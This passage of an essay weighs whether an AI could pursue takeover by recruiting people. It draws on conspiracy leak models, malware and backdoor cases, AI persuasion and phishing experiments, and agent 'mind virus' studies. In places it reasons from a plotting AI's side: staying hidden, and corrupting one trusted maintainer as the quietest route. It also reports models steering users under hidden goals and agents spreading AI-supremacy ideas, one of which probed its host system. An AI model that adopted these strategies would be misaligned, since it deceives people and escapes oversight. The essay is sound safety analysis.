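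The formula also overestimates how long very large groups can keep a secret, because it treats the chance of a leak within one year as the yearly rate of leaks. This caps the rate at one a year, so the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, however many people are involved. The 2016 paper gives just over three years for a plot by about 714,000 drug-company employees. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives 45 weeks for about 887,000. Most of the difference comes from counting in weeks instead of years. The flaw has little effect for 300 people.

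The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases, guessed how many people were involved and could not include secrets that never came out. Grimes's figure for PRISM, for instance, is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Leaving out secrets that people kept has the opposite effect, making the estimated rate too high, and nobody knows how many of those secrets there are.

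Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disputes the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Before Edward Snowden used documents to expose PRISM, a telephone company technician and two NSA employees had already disclosed related surveillance, with little result. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals for years, and a group of Black professionals who sent a protest to two national newspapers got no response. Hagen adds that many plots need to stay secret only until they succeed. He accepts that a larger group is more likely to be found out, all else being equal, but thinks the group's structure and the leaker's credibility matter too.

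Hagen's objections seem to me stronger than Grimes's estimate. If they are right, an AI would have a real chance of surviving a leak, particularly if the person who talks has no proof. But the examples come from powerful institutions that could discredit or ignore their critics, and an AI working in secret might not be able to do either.

### What greater intelligence could change

N is the easiest input for an AI to change, because it can write to more people without becoming more persuasive. Choosing recipients better would raise the chance that each one complies. Experiments on persuasion are a better guide to that chance than an invented 1%.

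More skilful writing could raise R, with the greatest effect when R is already close to 1. If each person has ten contacts, raising the chance of passing a message to each one from 5% to 9% increases the message's total reach fivefold, whereas raising it from zero to 4% increases the reach by only two thirds. It is unclear how reliably anyone could raise R this way. Watts and colleagues describe a contest in which a roomful of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites would attract the most visitors. A superintelligence might see patterns that the experts missed, but if success depends largely on chance, it would have to try many messages, and each attempt would give people another opportunity to notice what it was doing.

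The AI could also protect an instruction by keeping it simple, repeating it or putting it into code. But it can't give recipients more friends, and it can only partly control what they think is worth repeating. What happens after someone raises the alarm depends on people who may never have read the message. If an organisation starts acting on every report instead of one in ten, the chance that all 300 requests go unchallenged falls from 74% to 5%, even if its staff are as easy to fool as before.

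## What history shows about messages and malware carried by people

For decades, people have tried to use others to carry programs and messages into places they couldn't reach themselves. As far as anyone knows, no AI was behind the cases below, so they show what people could do on their own.

### ILOVEYOU

On 4 May 2000, emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began arriving in offices in Asia, then in Europe and the United States. Each had an attached program disguised as a love letter. Brock, testifying to the US Senate for the federal government's auditors, explained that the program did nothing unless the recipient ran it (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2000). When run, it overwrote files and tried to email itself to everyone in the recipient's address book.

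In the simple model, people have to receive a message and then decide to pass it on. ILOVEYOU needed only a careless click, because the program did the forwarding. The next person saw an email from someone they knew. To use invented figures, if each victim had 100 contacts and only 2% of them opened the attachment, R would be 2 and the outbreak would grow. Something similar happened in parts of the US government. Brock reports that staff at the Commerce and Justice departments received many of the emails and opened few. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million in a week, compared with 750,000 during the outbreak of Melissa, a 1999 virus that emailed itself only to the first 50 addresses in each address book.

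The outbreak spread quickly. The Finnish security company F-Secure received its first report at about 9 a.m. and had reports from more than 20 countries by 1 p.m., according to its *WARNING* (2000). *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000), from CERT/CC, a US centre that collects reports of computer attacks, reports more than 300,000 affected systems by 2 p.m. Eastern time and 420,000 by 6 p.m. By the following Monday, the count had risen only to 500,000 (CERT/CC, 2000), so much of the spread may have happened on the first day, although organisations busy cleaning up may also have been slow to report.

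The much larger numbers usually quoted have weaker support. BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives a figure of 45 million machines, but qualifies it with "reportedly" and doesn't identify who counted them. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Mobilizes Against Future Viruses* gives an estimate of 82 million. The reports to CERT/CC make half a million a reasonable minimum. The true figure was probably much higher, but nobody seems to know what it was.

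The cost estimates are no better. According to Brock, early ones ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and he declined to choose between them. The research firm Computer Economics cut its estimate from $10 billion to about $8.7 billion while some government systems were still offline. Two firms later published the same figure, $8.75 billion, but their agreement is weak evidence. Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* points out that both sold security services and used private models that outsiders couldn't check. They also disagreed about other outbreaks, such as SoBig in 2003, which one firm estimated at $30.9 billion and the other at $1.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Revealed* adds that most of ILOVEYOU's damage came from organisations cutting off their own networks to keep it out.

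The program's author gained nothing from the damage. Onel de Guzman, then a student in Manila, told the BBC's reporter nearly twenty years later that he couldn't afford internet access and wanted to steal other people's passwords. He had sent an earlier version only to people in the Philippines, because he needed passwords that worked locally. Then he made the program spread by itself, sent it to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He said he hadn't expected it to reach the US and Europe. He learned what had happened when his mother told him that police were looking for a hacker in Manila.

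This account suits de Guzman, who would rather people thought of him as a petty thief than a vandal. But Brock's testimony from 2000 supports part of it. He describes a component for stealing passwords, and says the accounts meant to receive them had reportedly been disabled early in the attack. De Guzman therefore probably gained very little from one of the fastest outbreaks in history. He escaped prosecution only because the Philippines had no law against hacking.

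Closing the password accounts was much easier than stopping the spread. The FBI's warning centre heard about the virus at 5:45 a.m., spent almost two hours trying to verify the report and put an alert on its website at 11 a.m. Of the 20 agencies that Brock's office contacted, 12 had first heard about the virus from their own staff and only two from the federal centre responsible for telling them. Some agencies blocked every email that mentioned ILOVEYOU, including the warnings. At least 14 versions of the virus appeared, some with new subject lines that got past the filters. But the stolen passwords all had to go to a few accounts, so closing those was enough to defeat de Guzman's purpose. An AI that wanted only disruption wouldn't have needed such accounts.

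### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had a much narrower target, Iran's Natanz plant, where thousands of centrifuges spun at high speed to enrich uranium. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), it was part of a secret American programme of cyberattacks that began under President Bush.

The plant probably had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program inside. According to the Iran Times, the attackers could have infected outside organisations that exchanged information with Natanz, then waited for someone to unknowingly take an infected USB stick into the plant.

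Stuxnet kept a record of each computer it infected, which gave investigators unusually good evidence of its route. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers targeted each of them one to three times from June 2009 to May 2010. They evidently started several chains of carriers, and they came back with new versions. The Iran Times, citing Symantec, says the first version infected its first computer only 12 hours after the attackers completed it.

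Stuxnet seems to have worked, at least partly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and the researchers thought Stuxnet could be the reason. By February 2011 they were more confident. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports their view that Stuxnet had slowed the nuclear programme but hadn't stopped Iran from adding to its stock of enriched uranium. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, so the attack probably destroyed about one in nine.

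Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the journalist David Sanger says that an engineer's computer picked up the program inside the plant and released it when he later went online. Sanger blames a programming mistake. Symantec's records instead suggest that many infections began at the five organisations and spread from there. Symantec had records of only a fraction of all infections, so both accounts could be partly true. But its evidence comes from the infected machines, while Sanger's account relies on what officials told reporters, so the records seem the better guide to where most of the spread began.

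The extra infections did little direct harm to the plan because, as the Iran Times explains, Stuxnet used most computers only as carriers and didn't damage them. But they made discovery much more likely, and security researchers found the program in June 2010. By then it had been spreading for about a year and had probably already broken the centrifuges. The New York Times reports that Obama decided to speed up the attacks even after Stuxnet became public.

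An AI couldn't assume it would do as well. The attackers were governments with intelligence services, and their goal was to damage a particular kind of machine, which was unusually easy to write into a program. A goal that depended on how people reacted would be much harder to specify in advance.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files that many versions of the Linux operating system include. For years, one unpaid volunteer maintained it mostly alone. In 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began to contribute. He made useful improvements over more than two years, while other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door, which would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected machines.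 Nobody has publicly established who he was, or whether he was one person.

This supply-chain attack needed much less from people than ILOVEYOU did, because nobody had to find a message exciting or open a strange attachment. One tired maintainer had to trust a helpful colleague. After that, the companies and volunteers who assemble Linux systems spread the malicious code by including the latest version, as they normally would.

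Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the back door by accident about five weeks after its release. He was measuring the speed of some database software when he noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then, the infected versions had reached mainly test releases and a few frequently updated versions of Linux, rather than the stable releases that most servers run. Security officials rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

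Freund's discovery was lucky, but it is hard to say whether the attackers' plan would have succeeded without it. Thousands of engineers use test releases, partly so that somebody will notice problems before everyone else gets them, and another engineer might have noticed the same delay a month later. But a slightly better program might have caused no delay at all. One would expect a superintelligence to write better programs, so the case is more worrying as a precedent than its outcome suggests.

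Two years of unpaid work is a lot for a person, but an AI could do it for many projects at once. In 2026, AI agents were involved in a similar attempt.

### How far messages usually travel

Messages depend on people to forward them, and most barely spread. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) tracked how products, links and other items spread in seven online settings. In each setting, the great majority of cascades (the trees formed when people pass something on) were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Often, even in the largest cascades, most people got the item directly from one of a few dominant individuals.

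A message can still reach a million people if someone with a million followers posts it. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson, Hofman and colleagues (2016) distinguished such broadcasts from messages that spread from person to person by measuring the average number of steps between every pair of people in a cascade. If one person sends a message directly to 99 others, the average is about 2, because most pairs are linked only through the sender. If 100 people pass it along in a single line, the average is about 34.

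They applied the measure to about a billion events on Twitter. Popular items spread in many different ways, including through some long chains. But scores were usually low, even for very large cascades, and an item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

Like the model, this evidence suggests that an AI would do better to write to many people directly than to rely on a long chain of sharing. Its most valuable helper might be someone with a huge audience. Recruiting that person is more like hiring or deceiving one helper than designing a perfect meme, but many people in the audience could check what that person said.

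### Whether false stories have an advantage

In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades, from 2006 to 2017, of stories that fact-checking organisations had judged. False stories reached more people and spread faster. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi and his colleagues attributed the difference to people, because automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate. They suggested that false stories did better because they were more novel.

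An AI that could invent any story would seem to have a large advantage over people who stuck to the truth. Later work suggests a simpler explanation for that advantage. When Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, almost all the differences in their shape disappeared. People may just have been slightly more likely to pass on false stories at each step. By the reach formula, even a small increase in R, from 0.8 to 0.9, doubles the total audience.

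The choice of stories also limits what the original study can show. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that are already attracting attention or argument, and they ignore most ordinary true news. The researchers partly addressed this problem by repeating their analysis on a separate set of stories that fact-checkers hadn't selected, and they got similar results. But the figures still describe contested stories on one website, and they measure retweets rather than beliefs or actions.

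### The attacks on phone masts

In the spring of 2020, some people in Britain acted on a rumour that 5G, a new generation of mobile phone networks, caused or worsened Covid-19. Several celebrities with large followings repeated the rumour. By early May, arsonists had attacked more than 70 phone masts, including one that served an emergency hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham, and strangers had abused or threatened telephone engineers in the street.

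Nobody had organised these people. They chose their own targets, brought their own materials and risked prison. This is strong evidence that online messages can lead people to take action that involves effort and personal risk.

Only a tiny share of the people who heard the rumour acted on it, though. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people in Britain heard it and 100 of them set fires. That would be one in 100,000. Mercier's argument that people often repeat rumours without acting on them fits nearly everyone who heard this one. Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons Ablaze*, surveyed 601 people in Britain and found that those who believed the rumour more strongly tended to be angrier, and that angrier people were more willing to justify violence. A survey like this can't show why a particular person lit a fire.

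The attackers were also bad at picking targets, and many of the masts they hit didn't carry 5G. An AI that started the rumour to disable a particular mast on a particular night would almost certainly have failed, though it would have done fairly well if it only wanted to frighten engineers and cause trouble for phone companies in general.

### Code and messages compared

The table scores the four cases in which somebody acted or a program ran. The phone-mast rumour had no known author with a plan, so the third condition in that case is whether the attacks matched the rumour.

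| Case | People act | Spreads onward | Serves the goal | Nobody stops it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | Yes, by opening an attachment | Yes, worldwide within a day | Probably very little | Failed: the password accounts closed early |
| Stuxnet | Yes, probably without knowing | Yes, much further than necessary | Partly: about 1,000 centrifuges, but enrichment continued | Held for about a year |
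| XZ Utils | Yes, by trusting a contributor | Partly, into test releases | No known success | Failed after about five weeks |
| 5G rumour | Yes, but very few | Yes, with help from celebrities | Loosely: many masts had no 5G | Mostly failed to prevent the early attacks |

In all three malware cases, the code was copied exactly, and ILOVEYOU changed only when people edited it. But the people who wrote the malware had little control over where it spread. De Guzman wanted ILOVEYOU to steal passwords in Manila, but it also reached the Pentagon.

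Messages can move people to do things that no program could make them do, such as climbing a fence at night with a can of petrol. But the author can't choose who will respond or what they will do, and can't easily stop them. Stuxnet's developers could program it to leave most machines alone, but nobody can write a rumour that affects only a hundred chosen people.

An AI might combine the two, using a message to get people to run a program that then does something precise. ILOVEYOU did this crudely. It got people to act but didn't solve the problem of control. The more successful plans in the table relied less on mass appeal. Stuxnet started with five chosen organisations, and the XZ Utils attack with one chosen maintainer.

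### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are famous because they were large or because someone caught them, so they are a poor sample of what people have tried. Most attempts fail without anyone writing about them. Brock testified that there were more than 53,000 named viruses by May 2000, with another 20 to 30 appearing every day. Most were fairly harmless or were caught by existing software, so judging from ILOVEYOU alone would overstate a typical virus's chances of success.

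Attempts that succeeded and stayed secret are also missing, which has the opposite effect. If Freund had ignored the half-second delay, the XZ Utils attack might be among them, and there is no way to count how many others are. Companies also have reasons to hide attacks they discover, such as the risk of lawsuits or a fall in their share price.

How much each of the two gaps matters probably depends on the method. A program that spreads as noticeably as ILOVEYOU can't stay secret, so nearly all the missing cases of that kind must be failures, and the famous cases make the method look more effective than it is. The same is true of mass rumours. In their studies, Goel and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting both the popular cascades and those that failed to spread, and their results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to start a meme. For a quiet attack through one trusted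 person, the missing cases could include many successes. The historical record is therefore least reliable for this kind of attack, which a careful AI would be most likely to choose.

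## Experiments on how far AI can change what people believe and do

Experiments avoid the problem of missing cases because researchers count the people who ignore a message as well as those who act on it. Researchers can also compare people who hear from an AI with similar people who don't.

### What human campaigners achieve

Election campaigns provide a baseline for human persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns. They estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. They then ran nine more experiments, which gave them about ten times as much evidence on personal contact, and the average effect was again zero.

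PoliSciData's summary of the paper lists two exceptions. Contact worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put a lot of effort into finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect tended to fade.

An AI might be good at finding persuadable people. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded to it. In one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition.

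### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position. The rest had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards, so one percentage point is one point on the scale.

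A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved people by 8.6 points, and one from March 2025 moved them by 11.8. The two were probably about the same size, but OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after the initial stage. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved people 3.5 points more. The researchers predicted a gain of 3.2 points from using 100 times as much computing power as the largest models then had. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence added about two points.

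Giving models a person's existing opinion, reasons and background helped much less, raising the effect by only 0.4 points on average. This is evidence against the idea that an AI could persuade almost anyone by finding the right words for them, but these models had only a short profile and a single conversation. An AI that had talked with someone for a year might do better.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so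 many claims so quickly.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested written messages of about 200 words, which are closer to what people forward. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. An AI that relied on a meme would therefore lose roughly a third of the effect it could have by talking to each person. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

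### Chatbots against debate champions and canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on UK policies. Participants chatted by text with either a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and weren't told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

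The researchers tried to get the best performance from the human experts. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 experts had qualified through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

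| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. No person's estimated persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

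The AI's lead seems to have come mainly from how fast it wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error under two points either way. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limit may have put an AI told to persuade through information at a particular disadvantage, and another approach might have suited short messages better.

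These results fit Karnofsky's version of the takeover argument better than Bostrom's. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater with extra coaching, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it understood people in a way humans can't. But Karnofsky's argument requires only a very large number of AIs with ordinary human skill, and these systems were already more skilled than that in a text conversation.

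Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months after the conversations, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### The donation test

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. The debaters' defeat doesn't test that prediction, but the fourth experiment comes closer to testing it because participants had to give something up.

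The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with people who chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

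At face value, this contradicts the prediction, because the canvassers were trained, the participants lost money by agreeing, and the AI did about three times as well. But it is only a partial test, mainly because giving money to children in need isn't clearly against the donor's interest. The donors knew where their money was going, and most would probably be happy with the choice on reflection. An AI with a harmful plan would need people to do something they would regret if they understood it.

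The sum was also tiny, at most £1 per person, and participants had only just received the money. Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than additional donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, which can account for at most about 6p of the 14.7p difference in the average donation per participant. An AI looking for a helper has to turn a refusal into a yes, so the difference in the share of people who gave is the better guide to how it would do.

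The canvassers also had to type their messages without pasting in prepared text, and they couldn't use their voice or appearance. A defender of the prediction could fairly argue that the AI won because it typed faster, though an AI could choose to work by text for that reason. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave, though this would matter little to an AI that needed a favour only once.

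The experiment therefore weakens the prediction without refuting it. It now looks doubtful that trained people can match AI whenever the listener has to give something up to agree, but whether they can match it when the choice would really harm the listener remains open. Testing that directly would require persuading people to harm themselves, which would be unethical.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

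Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided part of this problem by inventing the things people chose between. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Depending on the experiment, participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. In about half of these conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In the other half, it was told not to deceive.

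Participants then decided whether to commit what they believed was their own bonus money. In the investment experiments, both versions of the AI persuaded more people than the cards did to switch sides, and more to commit money to their choice. In the policy experiments, both versions changed more opinions and made more people willing to sign a petition, but didn't significantly increase donations. In the supplement experiments, neither version got significantly more people to spend money, and only the manipulative one got more people to switch. The cards in those experiments were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference.

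The researchers measured the effects straight after the conversation. They report them as odds ratios, which can't be compared with the percentage points in other studies. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. The experiments compared the AI with cards rather than trained people, so they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

The experiments are more informative about whether manipulation helps. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two versions usually achieved similar results, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less. An AI with a hidden purpose may therefore do just as well by behaving like an ordinary adviser. This weakens Mercier's argument that people protect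 themselves by asking what a speaker stands to gain, because an AI that behaves this way gives them little reason to ask.

### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

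Telling the model to argue using facts changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting it choose from a mixture of approaches increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 kinds of conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

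They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the rise in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI that wanted people to act would therefore do best to target those who already liked its goal or cover story.

Signing a petition also takes little effort. In a harder task, participants clicked a button repeatedly to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

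### Phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into doing something unsafe, usually clicking a link. It doesn't have to change the reader's opinion, so phishing experiments are a better guide to malware than the political experiments are. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails that GPT wrote got 30% to 44% of recipients to click. That was more than the 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails, but fewer than the 69% to 79% for emails that people designed with the help of psychological rules.

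A year later, AI had caught up with human experts, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which describes a test on 101 people. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and emails by AI alone each got 54%. AI with some human help got 56%. But the sample was small. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 25 people, and the experts' true click rate could have been 20 points higher or lower than the AI's.

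Even so, the difference between 12% and 54% would matter a great deal to a sender trying to stay hidden. If recipients respond independently, the sender needs to email 18 people for a 90% chance of at least one click at a 12% click rate, but only three at 54%, so far fewer people might report the email. These figures don't apply to requests for money or errands, because a click takes only a second and may not help the sender.

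Newer AI models may do better, but ethical concerns make this hard to measure. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate how suspicious emails seemed instead of measuring real clicks, because deceiving the emails' targets would raise serious ethical problems. Such ratings are a weak substitute, because people look at an email more carefully when asked to judge it than when clearing an inbox.

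### Paid participants and ordinary life

In the experiment with debaters, even random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers moved them by 6.9. Real election campaigns had about zero effect, perhaps because people hold their views on policies less firmly than their choice of candidate. The experiment also measured opinions within minutes, and its participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas most people outside a study can close the window.

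If one in ten of the people an AI contacted finished a 14-minute political conversation with it, and the AI moved those people by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone it contacted would be only about 1.3 points. Most of that shift would fade within months. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that an AI's influence may depend more on whom it can reach than on how well it argues.

An AI that people already use has much less trouble getting their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, often about things that matter to them, and they start the conversation themselves. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many such conversations would add up or whether users would get used to them. The experiments involved strangers, so they may underestimate how much influence a trusted assistant could have. They may also overestimate how much influence an AI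 would have when friends give competing advice.

### Conspiracy theories, and whether people pass them on

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth among 2,190 people who already believed one. The effect was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to theories about events that are still developing.

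In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions.

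Averages like these don't show how many people changed their beliefs a lot, and those people matter most to an AI that needs only a few believers. In the first experiment, 7% of participants who heard the case for a theory moved towards it by 40 points or more. Large changes in the other direction were more common, at 16%.

Accuracy instructions and later corrections both limited the damage. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them barely changed. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. The researchers corrected people immediately, for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show how long the false belief would have lasted otherwise. People targeted by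 a real campaign may never get a correction from someone who knows what the AI told them.

The last of the four experiments is a rare attempt to measure whether people would spread what an AI had told them. The other persuasion and phishing experiments measured only the effect on the person who talked to the AI or read its message. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their chosen theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers did not ask anyone to publish a post.

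Three of the four models in this experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised participants' belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they argued for it. The share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only about 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell.

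Arguments against a theory had a much larger effect on sharing. Across all four models, the percentage of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage willing to post against it rose by 22.2. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they think in private, since sharing something false can harm their reputation. If that is right, an AI could persuade many people, one at a time, of a false story that few of them would repeat. It would have less trouble spreading a message that was true, or that readers would be proud to share.

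## Experiments with ideas that spread between AI agents

Experimenting on people with a message designed to make each reader pass it on would be hard to justify. Researchers can run this experiment on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through many steps towards a goal. They can also erase an agent's memory, repeat the same meeting between agents many times and count how often the idea spreads. However, AI agents may spread ideas very differently from people.

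Self-spreading text for language models has existed for a few years. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier project, Morris II, with showing that self-copying instructions could spread through applications built on such models. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes instructions that pass directly from one model to another, and reports that self-copying attacks worked better than ordinary ones in most of the situations tested.

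### A team of six agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by open persuasion. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on, and they call those agents infected. To find effective wordings, they had a language model repeatedly revise a pool of texts and kept those that spread best.

In the first setting, six agents shared a workspace and a list of programming tasks. One of them started with one of four ideologies in its instructions, which it promoted to the others. It could only send messages. Two of the ideologies were mostly benign: the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems. The other two were harmful: the global dominance of one country (China, Germany or the United States) and the dominance of AI over humans.

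At the end of the session, each of the other agents received a notice that it was about to lose its record of the conversation and should write what mattered in its memory file. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that merely retold a story about a whale scored 1. To score 3, it had to do more, such as propose its own ways to protect whales. The researchers had also tried scoring the conversations, but agents sometimes went along with an idea in messages without adopting it.

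The idea of AI welfare spread among agents running on five of the six models tested. Agents running on the sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, failed to write the idea in their memory files, apparently because the model lacked the ability. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

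Infected agents often neglected their programming. One group planned a project to translate whale sounds and wanted to contact researchers, but had no email. Agents that adopted AI supremacy wrote manifestos and discussed how to deal with teammates who hadn't joined. They rarely did anything more dangerous, though in one of 20 trials an agent probed the computer system it was running on.

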